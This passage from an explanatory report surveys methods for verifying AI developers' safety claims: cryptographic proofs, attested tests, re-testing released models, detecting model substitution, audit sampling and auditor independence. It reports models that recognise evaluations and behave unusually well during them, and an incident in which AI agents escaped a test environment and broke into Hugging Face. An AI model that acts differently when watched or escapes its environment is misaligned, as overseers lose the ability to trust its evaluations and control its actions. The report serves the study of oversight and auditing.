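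In the simplest arrangement, the proof convinces only the auditor who takes part, but the auditor can sign the commitment so that others can rely on it. Other kinds of proof are files that anyone can check. A customer can also ask for a proof that a particular answer came from the committed model.

The main difficulty with mathematical proofs is the computing time they need. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang review earlier systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. One took about an hour for a model of 81 million parameters. A faster one took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass of one input through a model of 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 1,000 requests would take more than ten days, even if each needed only one pass.

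Those proof systems also replace a GPU's rounded decimal arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable when checking a model's answers but not when checking how a company trained the model.

Researchers have since found much faster methods that give up some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds, with moderately larger proofs. The method depends on statistical properties that the researchers confirmed in an image classifier and in Llama-2-7B. Several natural ways of cheating failed in their experiments, but a determined producer may find others that work.

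They also describe a version with two competing servers. If the servers disagree about the output, the verifier can identify the correct one in a number of rounds that grows very slowly with the size of the calculation. This method needs at least one honest server, so a company that runs both could make them agree on a false answer.

### What a proof of training data covers

A proof of training shows that a model resulted from a particular dataset and training procedure. PAL\*M and Laminator use hardware to attest this, and cryptographers have tried to prove it with mathematics alone. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that existing methods would make a large training run about 500,000 times as expensive. The best system they found took about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters.

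A June 2026 proposal avoids most of the computation needed to prove a whole training run by checking only a sample of steps. The company commits to its dataset, starting parameters and model architecture before training. During training it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and a device that the auditor controls records traffic between the machines. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the company has to prove that the committed procedure produced those results. The company can't know in advance which steps the auditor will pick.

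Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. Nobody has built it yet, and the researchers expect a working demonstration to take about three years. They list thirteen unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, or the later training stage that uses rewards.

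The auditor's device is essential. Without it, the company would write all the commitments and could invent a consistent set for a training run that never took place, just as it could put a false entry in a valid chain.

Even a perfect proof of training leaves questions about the data. If Meta had proved that it trained LLaMA 2 on a dataset with a certain hash, readers would still know only that the data were a "new mix" from public sources. A company could also start from a model it had already trained on other data, unless the proof goes back to the starting parameters. To learn where the data came from, the verifier needs evidence from the people or organisations that supplied them.

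### A valid proof of a misleading score

A mathematical proof can also be valid but misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) studied producers who know the test before they commit to their model. The researchers built models that could pass an audit with more than 99 percent accuracy but scored below 30 percent on new examples of the same kind. The proof system worked correctly, because the models did achieve the higher accuracy on the test.

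Their main experiments used decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on data such as census and credit records. Preliminary results suggest that neural networks have the same weakness. Of nine earlier proof systems they reviewed, six were at least partly exposed, often because the designers allowed for public test sets. A similar problem would arise if a developer trained a language model on the answers to a public benchmark.

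To prevent this, the company commits to its model before the auditor draws new test examples, and then proves its score on them. It can't adapt the model to those examples without breaking the commitment.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how many examples the auditor needs. Let t be the error rate the auditor will tolerate and δ a safety margin. The model passes if its measured error is at most t + δ. With n examples, the chance of failing a model whose true error is at most t, or of passing one whose true error exceeds t + 2δ, is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 10,000 examples and a margin of 2 percentage points, this chance is less than 1 in 1,000. For the same bound with a margin of 1 point, the auditor needs 40,000 examples.

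This general formula is too cautious for rare events such as the example company's harmful replies, and a direct calculation is more informative. Suppose the auditor drew 1,000 requests after the commitment and the model complied with 12. A model with a true rate of 2.7 percent would comply with 12 or fewer in only about one in 1,000 such tests. The auditor could therefore be fairly sure that the true rate is below 2.7 percent, at least for the kind of request tested.

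In this procedure, the company sees the test examples after it commits, so the auditor needs new ones each time. Attestable Audits avoids this by keeping the test encrypted outside the enclave. But if the company owns the machine and can break into the enclave, it may be able to read the test and prepare its next model for it.

### The case against relying on verifiability

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that verifying a claim with cryptography or statistics first requires turning a complicated governance question into something a computer can check. They argue that the field does this using shared assumptions that it has not examined and that contain systematic fallacies. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, so verification may lead people to trust developers they shouldn't. They want the field to develop non-technical checks alongside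 technical ones.

Suppose the example company's safety team has 5,000 harmful requests in five groups and has already tried them all on the model.

| Type of request | Harmful replies in 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Fraud | 12 |
| Weapons | 25 |
| Self-harm | 30 |
| Harassment | 40 |
| Hacking | 48 |

The overall rate is 155 in 5,000, or 3.1 percent. The company runs only the fraud requests in an enclave and publishes the attested result, "12 of 1,000 harmful requests". The model, the program, the requests and the count are all genuine. The attestation includes a hash of the requests, but a reader cannot tell from the hash that they are all about fraud. A zero-knowledge proof of the same score would also be valid but misleading.

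A verifier who obtained the requests would notice that four groups were missing. A more careful company would take requests from all five groups and choose those that its model usually refuses. It could also run a genuine mixed test 20 times in the enclave and publish only the attestation of the best result.

Paris and colleagues are therefore right that verification can make a misleading claim look stronger. Luck and colleagues found the same weakness in published systems, and their experiment is stronger evidence than an example about an invented company. The danger grows if readers take "attested" to mean "safe".

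The argument is weaker as a reason to avoid these tools. Without attestation, the company could still choose a favourable test, and it could also invent the count or test a different model. Attestation removes some of these options and adds none. It makes matters worse only if the verifier stops asking about the choice of test, or if a regulator accepts the attestation instead of an inspection. Luck and colleagues' remedy shows that better procedures can close some of the loopholes.

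### Committing to the test and logging every run

A verifier can apply that remedy to the example company without any zero-knowledge proofs:

1. The company registers the hash of its model, along with the instructions, filters and settings that customers get, in a transparency log.
2. An outsider then draws 1,000 requests at random from all 5,000.
3. The test program registers a numbered start entry before it loads the requests, and stops if it does not get a receipt.
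4. The program registers the result, whatever it is. A start entry without a result needs an explanation.

If the true rate is 3.1 percent, the outsider's sample should produce about 31 harmful replies, and the chance of 12 or fewer is below 1 in 10,000. The start entry remains even if the company abandons a run that is going badly, so if it tries 20 times, the verifier can see 20 entries and ask for all the results.

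The log covers only runs that use this program, so the company can still rehearse on other computers, where nobody counts the attempts. Rehearsal gives little advantage if the final requests are new, but here the company wrote the 5,000 requests itself and could train the model to refuse them. The outsider should add requests that the company has never seen, and the company should register its model before it receives them. Publishing the test in advance would prevent the company from changing it later but would also let the company prepare. The outsider can avoid both problems by registering only a hash of the new requests and revealing them after the company has registered its model.

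The effect is different for each part of the company's claim.

| Part of the claim | Attested run on a test the company chose | With advance commitment, an outside draw and a log of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | The hash identifies the tested model | The company also fixed the model before seeing the final requests |
| Which test | The hash identifies the requests, which may be favourable | The company can no longer pick the easy ones |
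| Which conditions | Known, if the attestation covers the settings and filters | Fixed in advance |
| Which result | The program's count is genuine, but the grader may be poor | No change, unless the outsider also chooses the grader |
| Who approved it | Nothing | Nothing |
| What is missing | Nothing | Unpublished runs of the registered program show up, but private runs do not |

These methods assume that the hardware is sound and that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. Volkswagen's cars, for example, behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. The verifier needs to observe the model that users get.

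Someone also has to decide which requests belong in the 5,000 before anyone can sample them fairly. If they are all questions to a chatbot, the procedure gives an accurate rate for chatbot questions, but the company's safety case is about an agent that moves money.

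## Repeating the test on the model that users get

The example company's model card reports that the released model complied with 12 of 1,000 harmful requests. An outsider can check that figure by buying access to the agent and running a new test, without seeing any of the company's files. If the agent that customers use complies far more often, the card is misleading, even if every seal and attestation behind it is valid.

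The outsider has to test the same model that customers get, using requests that resemble the company's but the company has not seen. The test also has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose the outsider writes 1,000 new requests about the kinds of harm that the card names, and the agent complies with 45. Two honest tests of one model rarely give the same count, so the outsider compares the gap of 3.3 percentage points with its standard error, which measures how much two such tests typically differ by chance. For tests of n₁ and n₂ requests, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where p is the rate in both tests combined. Here p is 57 in 2,000, or 2.85 percent, and the standard error is about 0.74 points, so the gap is about 4.4 standard errors. If the true rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least that large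 would appear in fewer than one comparison in 50,000.

A tester who sends 100 requests and gets 4 harmful replies measures a similar rate, 4 percent, but has much weaker evidence. If the company's figure of 1.2 percent were correct, about 3 in 100 such tests would still produce 4 or more harmful replies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the tester's result runs from about 1.1 to 9.9 percent, which includes the company's figure.

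Small tests are even less reliable when many people run them. If 20 outsiders each sent 100 requests to a model that gives harmful replies to 1.2 percent of requests, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one of them got 4 or more. That person would be the most likely to publish. A verifier should treat an alarming result from 100 requests as a reason to run a larger test with new requests.

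The size of the company's own test limits what an outsider can show. Suppose the version the company tested had a true rate of 1.2 percent and the released version has a true rate of 2.4 percent. Because the company's count from 1,000 requests is itself uncertain, the outsider would need about 3,600 requests for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

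### Innocent explanations to rule out

A gap of 4.4 standard errors practically rules out chance, but it doesn't show that anyone lied. The two tests may have differed in ways that neither side intended.

| Possible explanation | How it could cause the gap | How the outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The outsider's requests are harder or cover more kinds of harm | Send the company's own 1,000 requests to the released model |
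| Settings | The company's test used different instructions or a different degree of randomness | Ask for the settings file and repeat the test with those settings |
| Model version | The company updated the model after publishing the card | Compare the dates and ask for access to the earlier version |
| Grader | The outsider counts partial answers as compliance and the company doesn't | Have both graders mark both sets of replies |

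Each check changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. If the company's own requests produce about 12 harmful replies, the requests explain the difference. The outsider's requests may be harder, or the company may have picked easy ones or trained the model to refuse them. If the count stays near 45, something else explains the difference.

Differences between graders can account for a large part of a gap. Suppose 20 of the outsider's 45 harmful replies are partial answers that the company's grader would have passed as refusals. That leaves 25 against 12, a gap of only 2.2 standard errors. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". This raised the overall scores of two models in the same series, one from 36 to 43 and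 the other from 49 to 50, although neither model had changed.

If the company refuses to share its requests and settings, the outsider can still report that the published rate does not hold for new requests under a customer's conditions, but would need more evidence to accuse the company of lying.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. One of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where visitors type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Neowin's *Unmodified Llama 4 Maverick ranks below rivals following Meta cheating allegations* (2025) reports that users soon noticed that the public Maverick behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard, which was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

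Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on services still adjusting their software to the new models. He also denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that".

In a statement on 8 April, which Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena would update its own policies. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons on which visitors had voted. According to The Decoder, the experimental model consistently gave longer replies in these comparisons, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena's ranking corrected for style, the model fell from second place to fifth.

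LMArena then added the version that Meta had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and it ranked 32nd. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had tuned the experimental version for chat.

The re-test was strong evidence because LMArena kept the website and the voting the same and changed the model. Meta had also made the model's files public, so it could not give LMArena a special copy. The result showed that the second-place ranking did not apply to the model that people could download. The drop of 30 places probably makes the difference look larger than it was, since The Decoder notes that neighbouring models' scores are often very close.

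The re-test could not show why Meta had entered a different version. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly called its entry experimental. But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the public model. These facts fit both deliberate deception and a generous reading of the rules.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as also saying in the interview that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The remark describes a motive and a practice that went beyond one leaderboard, neither of which LMArena's test could have shown. But LeCun was leaving to found his own company, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell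 a researcher like me what to do* adds that, by his own account, he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. His account may therefore be second-hand, and the team's messages or test files would be better evidence.

LMArena's rules had made selective reporting easy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted as many as 27 Meta variants in private testing in a single month before the release. LMArena did not require developers to publish the scores of such variants, or guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matched the public one. Even if all 27 variants had been equally good, the best score among them would on average have been about two standard errors too high. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper recommends that LMArena publish every score and never allow one to be withdrawn.

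### When the company recognises the tester

LMArena could use public files, but the example company's agent runs only on the company's servers. The company decides which model answers each request, so it can route a known tester's requests to a more cautious version. It may not need to know who the tester is, because 1,000 harmful requests in an afternoon look nothing like a customer's work. Volkswagen's software similarly detected the emissions test from its conditions.

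*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a related case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were using Meta's public search tool, the Ad Library, to look for fraudulent advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that came up. The platform then looked better in the regulators' searches than it did to its users, although the search tool itself worked normally.

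The tester's main defence is anonymity. It can open an ordinary customer account under a name that the company does not associate with testing, spread the requests over several weeks and mix them with everyday work. It should also send the same 1,000 requests through its official test account. If the official account yields 13 harmful replies and the anonymous one 45, the company must have treated the two accounts differently, because the prompts and the grader were identical. The company may suspend the anonymous account for breaking its usage rules, so a regulator would be wise to first secure the right to test this way.

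A company could also behave well during the test period and change the model afterwards. Godinot and colleagues note that the algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of Facebook and political polarisation. Repeating the test every month with fresh requests would reveal a change in the rate, although an ordinary update could also cause one.

### Whether two interfaces serve the same model

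Harmful replies are rare, so counting them is an inefficient way to find out whether two accounts reach the same model. A tester can learn more from the full text of ordinary replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted reference and from the interface under test. It then counts how many characters match, position by position, in pairs of replies from the same source and in pairs from different sources.

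Suppose the reference gives the replies "cat" and "car", which match in two positions, and the interface gives "dog" and "dot", which also match in two. The four pairs with one reply from each source have 0, 1, 0 and 0 matches, an average of 0.25. The test statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5. If both sources served the same model, replies would match about as often across sources as within them, and the statistic would be close to zero. To find out how large the statistic can get by chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates it each time.

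The test had a median success rate of 77.4 percent at detecting changes such as compression or watermarking, using an average of 10 replies to each of 25 prompts. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial interfaces that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the models Meta had published. Some differed as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine audited providers, and the test flagged none of its interfaces.

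Replies can differ in wording even when the provider has not swapped the model, because many providers put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each customer's request. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added such prompts to five models without changing the models themselves. Gao and colleagues' test then wrongly reported a different model in 67 percent of cases, and a newer test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), did so in 53 percent.

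Wang and colleagues reduced false alarms to 7 percent by examining the model's choice of tools. Their test offers the model several interchangeable tools, such as three calendars with different names, and records which one it picks. Models have stable preferences that an added prompt seldom changes. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. They also cite a survey in which 11 of 24 resold interfaces failed an identity check, including one that sold a small open model as GPT-5. The survey's check relied on text, so added prompts may explain some of the failures.

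A dishonest provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor runs the claimed model and scores how unlikely each reply would be from that model. A provider's ordinary settings shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for that shift, then counts the replies that still look out of place.

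When a cheaper model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of the 26 honest interfaces. On short replies, the two older text tests detected none of the main substitutions once the researchers had set them to tolerate the same honest variation. One substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. When it answered 10 percent of requests, *API-TAIL* detected it 42 percent of the time on short replies but practically never when replies could run to 400 tokens.

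The method needs a copy of the claimed model, which the example company does not publish. An outsider can still use responses from the official test account as the reference and compare them with responses from the anonymous account. The prompts should include harmful requests as well as ordinary ones, because a special version for testers might differ only in what it refuses.

### Hiding which answers count

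Some audits cannot be anonymous, for instance when a regulator orders a company to answer questions. Godinot and colleagues studied how easily a company can fake such an audit. Suppose an auditor asks a lender's program for decisions on 200 men and 200 women and allows their approval rates to differ by at most 10 percentage points. The program approves 120 men (60%) and 98 women (49%), a gap of 11 points. The lender can pass by changing two women's refusals to approvals, which reduces the gap to 10 points.

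The researchers propose hiding the 400 applicants among many more. The two sides agree on 2,000 applicants, and the lender decides on all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then fetches 400 answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the lender from learning which entries the auditor has read. To cheat, the lender now has to alter answers throughout the larger set. The researchers' formula shows that 220 altered answers are enough for a 95 percent chance of passing. That formula is cautious, and an ordinary estimate for approval rates near one half gives about 85.

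More alterations give the auditor more chances to catch one. The auditor can include canaries, which are applicants whose true decisions it already knows, perhaps because it has used the public service as a customer. Suppose it includes five, each with an 80 percent chance of going unrecognised. If two of 400 answers are altered, the auditor has about a 2 percent chance of catching an alteration. The chance rises to 16 percent if 85 of 2,000 answers are altered, and to 37 percent if 220 of 2,000 are.

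In calculations based on three real datasets, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But where the smaller group made up only 8 percent of the data, the chance stayed very small even with 50 canaries. The method also can't stop a company from answering all 2,000 questions with a different model. Only the canaries could reveal that, so the auditor still needs some true answers from outside the official interface. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that this second source can be useful even if it doesn't match the interface perfectly.

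*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) finds that if an audit relies only on questions and answers, a platform with a large enough model can always adapt its answers to the audit without losing much accuracy. The paper argues that regulators need deeper access.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can mislead even if nobody at the company has adapted anything, because some models notice they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this Anthropic model, released in September 2025, openly showed such awareness about 13 percent of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. The figure excludes cases where the model noticed but did not say so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, bad behaviour became more frequent in some tests.

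OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor.

If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, both the outsider's count of 45 and the company's 12 could be too low. A low rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high rate is of danger. Requests adapted from real customers' work, with their permission, should be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

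### Re-running work that never gives the same output twice

A model card's score describes a lasting property of the model, so a new test can replace the old one. An audit trail instead describes particular events. Suppose the example company's trail records that in March the agent read a supplier's contract and reported that a payment was due. A verifier can give the agent the same contract again, but the reply will probably be worded differently even if the record is honest.

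In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, Alimoğlu (2026) tested a way to allow for this. The producer commits to hashes of each step's input, output and context, and to a rule for comparing outputs. A challenger later runs the step several times on the same input. Software measures the distance in meaning between the recorded output and each new one, and the record passes if the median distance is below a threshold.

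Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions in the experiment, with five re-runs each. Alimoğlu compared a fixed threshold of 0.608, chosen on separate questions, with one calculated for each record. The per-record threshold is the average distance between that record's re-runs plus one standard deviation.

| Recorded answer | Rejected with the fixed threshold | Rejected with a threshold for each record |
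|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Copied from an unrelated question | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| False answer to the right question | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False answer designed to pass the fixed threshold | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| False answer designed to pass the threshold for each record | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The fixed threshold had to be high enough for the questions with the most variable answers, which made it far too loose for the others. Honest answers had a median distance of 0.088 from their re-runs, about a seventh of the threshold. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, but it passed the test under both thresholds. Its distance was only 0.115 because the measure responds much more to an answer's topic than to its facts.

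More re-runs did not help the fixed threshold, which caught 3 of 29 false answers with one re-run and 2 with five. Extra runs measure the distance more precisely, but a false answer that is close enough to pass stays close. A threshold based on how much the re-runs vary helped much more. If five re-runs differ by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold for that record is 0.20. A recorded answer at a distance of 0.24 then fails, although it would easily pass the fixed threshold. The new rule needs enough re-runs to estimate the variation, and with three it wrongly rejected 3 of 15 honest answers. These are small numbers from one simple system, so the rates may be quite different for an agent that moves money.

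Alimoğlu stresses that a match shows only that the recorded answer is plausible, not that the recorded run took place. The example company could run its agent on the supplier's contract today and record the reply as being from March. The re-runs would probably match it, and only a timestamp from March would expose the false date.

Re-runs also cannot check information that came from outside the agent. If the agent had looked up a bank balance, the verifier would have to feed the recorded balance into the re-run, and the answer would match the record even if that balance was false. A re-run can show that the agent would have asked a manager to approve the payment, but not whether the manager approved it. To find that out, the verifier needs the bank's or the login service's records, or has to ask the manager.

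## Sending in auditors and hearing from insiders

If the verifier asks the manager, the answer may show whether anybody read the contract before approving the payment, which neither the bank's records nor the login service's can show.

The same problem comes up in the example company's safety case. The company writes that its safety board met on 14 May and accepted the remaining risk, and it holds minutes that it sealed the same evening. Anyone can write minutes for a meeting that never took place, as Delve allegedly did for its clients. It is much harder to get six people to give consistent accounts of such a meeting when an auditor asks each of them who raised objections and how long the discussion lasted.

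Staff can also explain gaps in the records. A log may show that the safety team dropped a hacking test in April, but the engineer who ran it knows whether the team dropped it because it was faulty or because the results were embarrassing. An auditor can show employees the records that carry their names and ask whether they recognise them. If a tester remembers counting 31 harmful replies and the file lists 12, the auditor has reason to suspect that someone altered the file, even if all the company's files agree.

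People also lie or keep quiet. Daihatsu's own auditors learned nothing from interviews, but staff later told the outside committee about the manipulated raw data. By then the company had already admitted wrongdoing and outsiders were asking the questions, so staff probably had less to lose by talking.

### Choosing the records and going to the source

The auditor, not the company, should choose which records to examine. For the audit trail, the auditor gets a complete list of the 10,000 runs and keeps a copy, so that the company cannot change the list later. The auditor then draws run numbers at random and reveals them only on arrival, because a company that learned them three weeks ahead would have time to alter those files.

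The auditor should take the files from the systems that created them. A spreadsheet exported by the company may leave out rows, so the auditor either uses a read-only account on the live database or watches an administrator run the search and reads the search terms. A filter such as "approved runs only" would hide every unapproved payment.

The auditor must then check each sampled entry against something outside the log, which financial auditors call vouching. For a payment, the auditor looks up the bank's entry, the login record and the contract, and speaks to the manager who approved it. Vouching can expose an invented or altered entry but not a missing one, so the auditor also uses tracing, which works in the opposite direction. The auditor picks payments from the bank's list, or complaints from customers, and looks for the matching runs in the trail.

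Interviews work best one at a time, without the interviewee's boss in the room, and close enough together that people can't compare their accounts. The auditor asks what happened first and shows the record afterwards, since people tend to agree with a document in front of them. The junior staff who ran the tests are at least as important to interview as the managers who signed the results. Honest people remember the same meeting differently, so small contradictions are normal and identical phrases are a reason for suspicion. Calendars, door-badge records and chat messages from the day can help settle which account is right.

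### How many records to check

Nobody can interview people about 10,000 runs. Suppose a share f of the records is false, and the auditor has a chance d of recognising a false record when examining it. One record picked at random then exposes the fraud with probability fd and fails to do so with probability 1 − fd. If the auditor examines n records, the chance of catching at least one false record is

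1 − (1 − fd)^n.

The table gives the result for a sample of 300 from the example company's 10,000 runs.

| False records | Chance of recognising one (d) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (f = 1%) | 1 | 95% |
| 100 (f = 1%) | 0.5 | 78% |
| 100 (f = 1%) | 0.05 | 14% |
| 5 (f = 0.05%) | 1 | 14% |

A sample of 300 is good at finding widespread falsification by a careless company. It is poor at finding five false approvals, however skilled the auditor is, and equally poor at finding a hundred forgeries that only one examination in twenty would expose. If the auditor reads only the harness's own log, the chance that examining a forged record exposes it (d) can be close to zero, and then no sample is large enough.

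The 78 percent is also optimistic, because the formula assumes that each false record gives the auditor an independent chance of detecting the fraud. One person may have forged all the records in the same way. If the auditor has a 50 percent chance of knowing that method, and otherwise misses every forgery, the chance of detection falls to about 48 percent.

The auditor would have to examine about 4,500 of the 10,000 records to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of five false ones. Targeting the sample helps far more than enlarging it. If all five are among the trail's 1,200 payments, a sample of 300 payments has a 76 percent chance of including at least one, compared with 14 percent for 300 records drawn from the whole trail. Auditors therefore usually combine a random sample, which the company cannot predict, with a close check of the records it would gain most from falsifying.

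Software can read every record first. At the rates Dai and colleagues measured for Claude, it would flag at least one of the five false records about 97 percent of the time, along with roughly 500 honest ones. A person could then examine about 500 records instead of 4,500. This only works if the false records are about as noticeable as the ones in that test.

The alternative may be to leave the material unread. In the summer of 2026, two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". They rated the agents' judgement and reliability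 as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Who hires the auditor

An auditor may recognise a false record and say nothing, especially if the audited company pays the fee. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have their emissions audited, and the factories hired and paid the auditors.

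Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they took 473 factories and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for two years. The others kept the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
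- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the factory could not reward or punish them.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in factory smoke, but repeated measurements put the true share at 59 percent. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, much like the altered chest measurement at Daihatsu. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most.

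Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the terms of the work mattered more than the auditors' individual honesty. But because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The technicians could also remeasure the same chimney, which is easier than repeating an interview about why a company dropped a test.

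### Assurance levels for AI audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) address the same conflict of interest in audits of AI companies. They define such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for a body that audits the auditors.

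The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

| Level | What the paper recommends or expects |
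|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and a starting point for all developers of the most capable models |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies, with more non-public information and less reliance on their statements |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company |

The last row matters most to a verifier who suspects the producer. An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can catch a dishonest company, but a clean result cannot show that the company was honest. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. These organisations assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing, so they might be inclined to exaggerate what audits can do. That makes their admission that the two highest levels are out of reach more credible.

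### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since January, companies have given some outsiders much more internal access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) explains that third parties had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although many risks depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

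Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removals. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

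Only METR has these terms. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. A verifier who reads that "an independent evaluator" reviewed an Anthropic model therefore needs to know which tier the evaluator was in.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. The company promises "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with the staff responsible for the work, according to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms differ by assessor.

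Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. They can read safety case documents and transcripts of earlier tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI's board-level safety committee receives the full report. Transluce will disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it says its access is not "employee-like".

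The table compares the two arrangements with the reformed system in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | A random draw | The company, by agreement | The company, by agreement |
| Who pays | A central fund | Not the company | Not the company, which covers only computing, equipment and office space |
| Who decides what the auditor sees | The state's audit rules | METR, within access like that of Anthropic's risk teams | OpenAI |
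| Who can hold back findings | Nobody at the factory, since reports went to the regulator | Anthropic, for narrow categories | OpenAI, for non-public information and internal-only models |
| Who repeats the auditor's work | Independent technicians, on a random sample | No announced arrangement | No announced arrangement |

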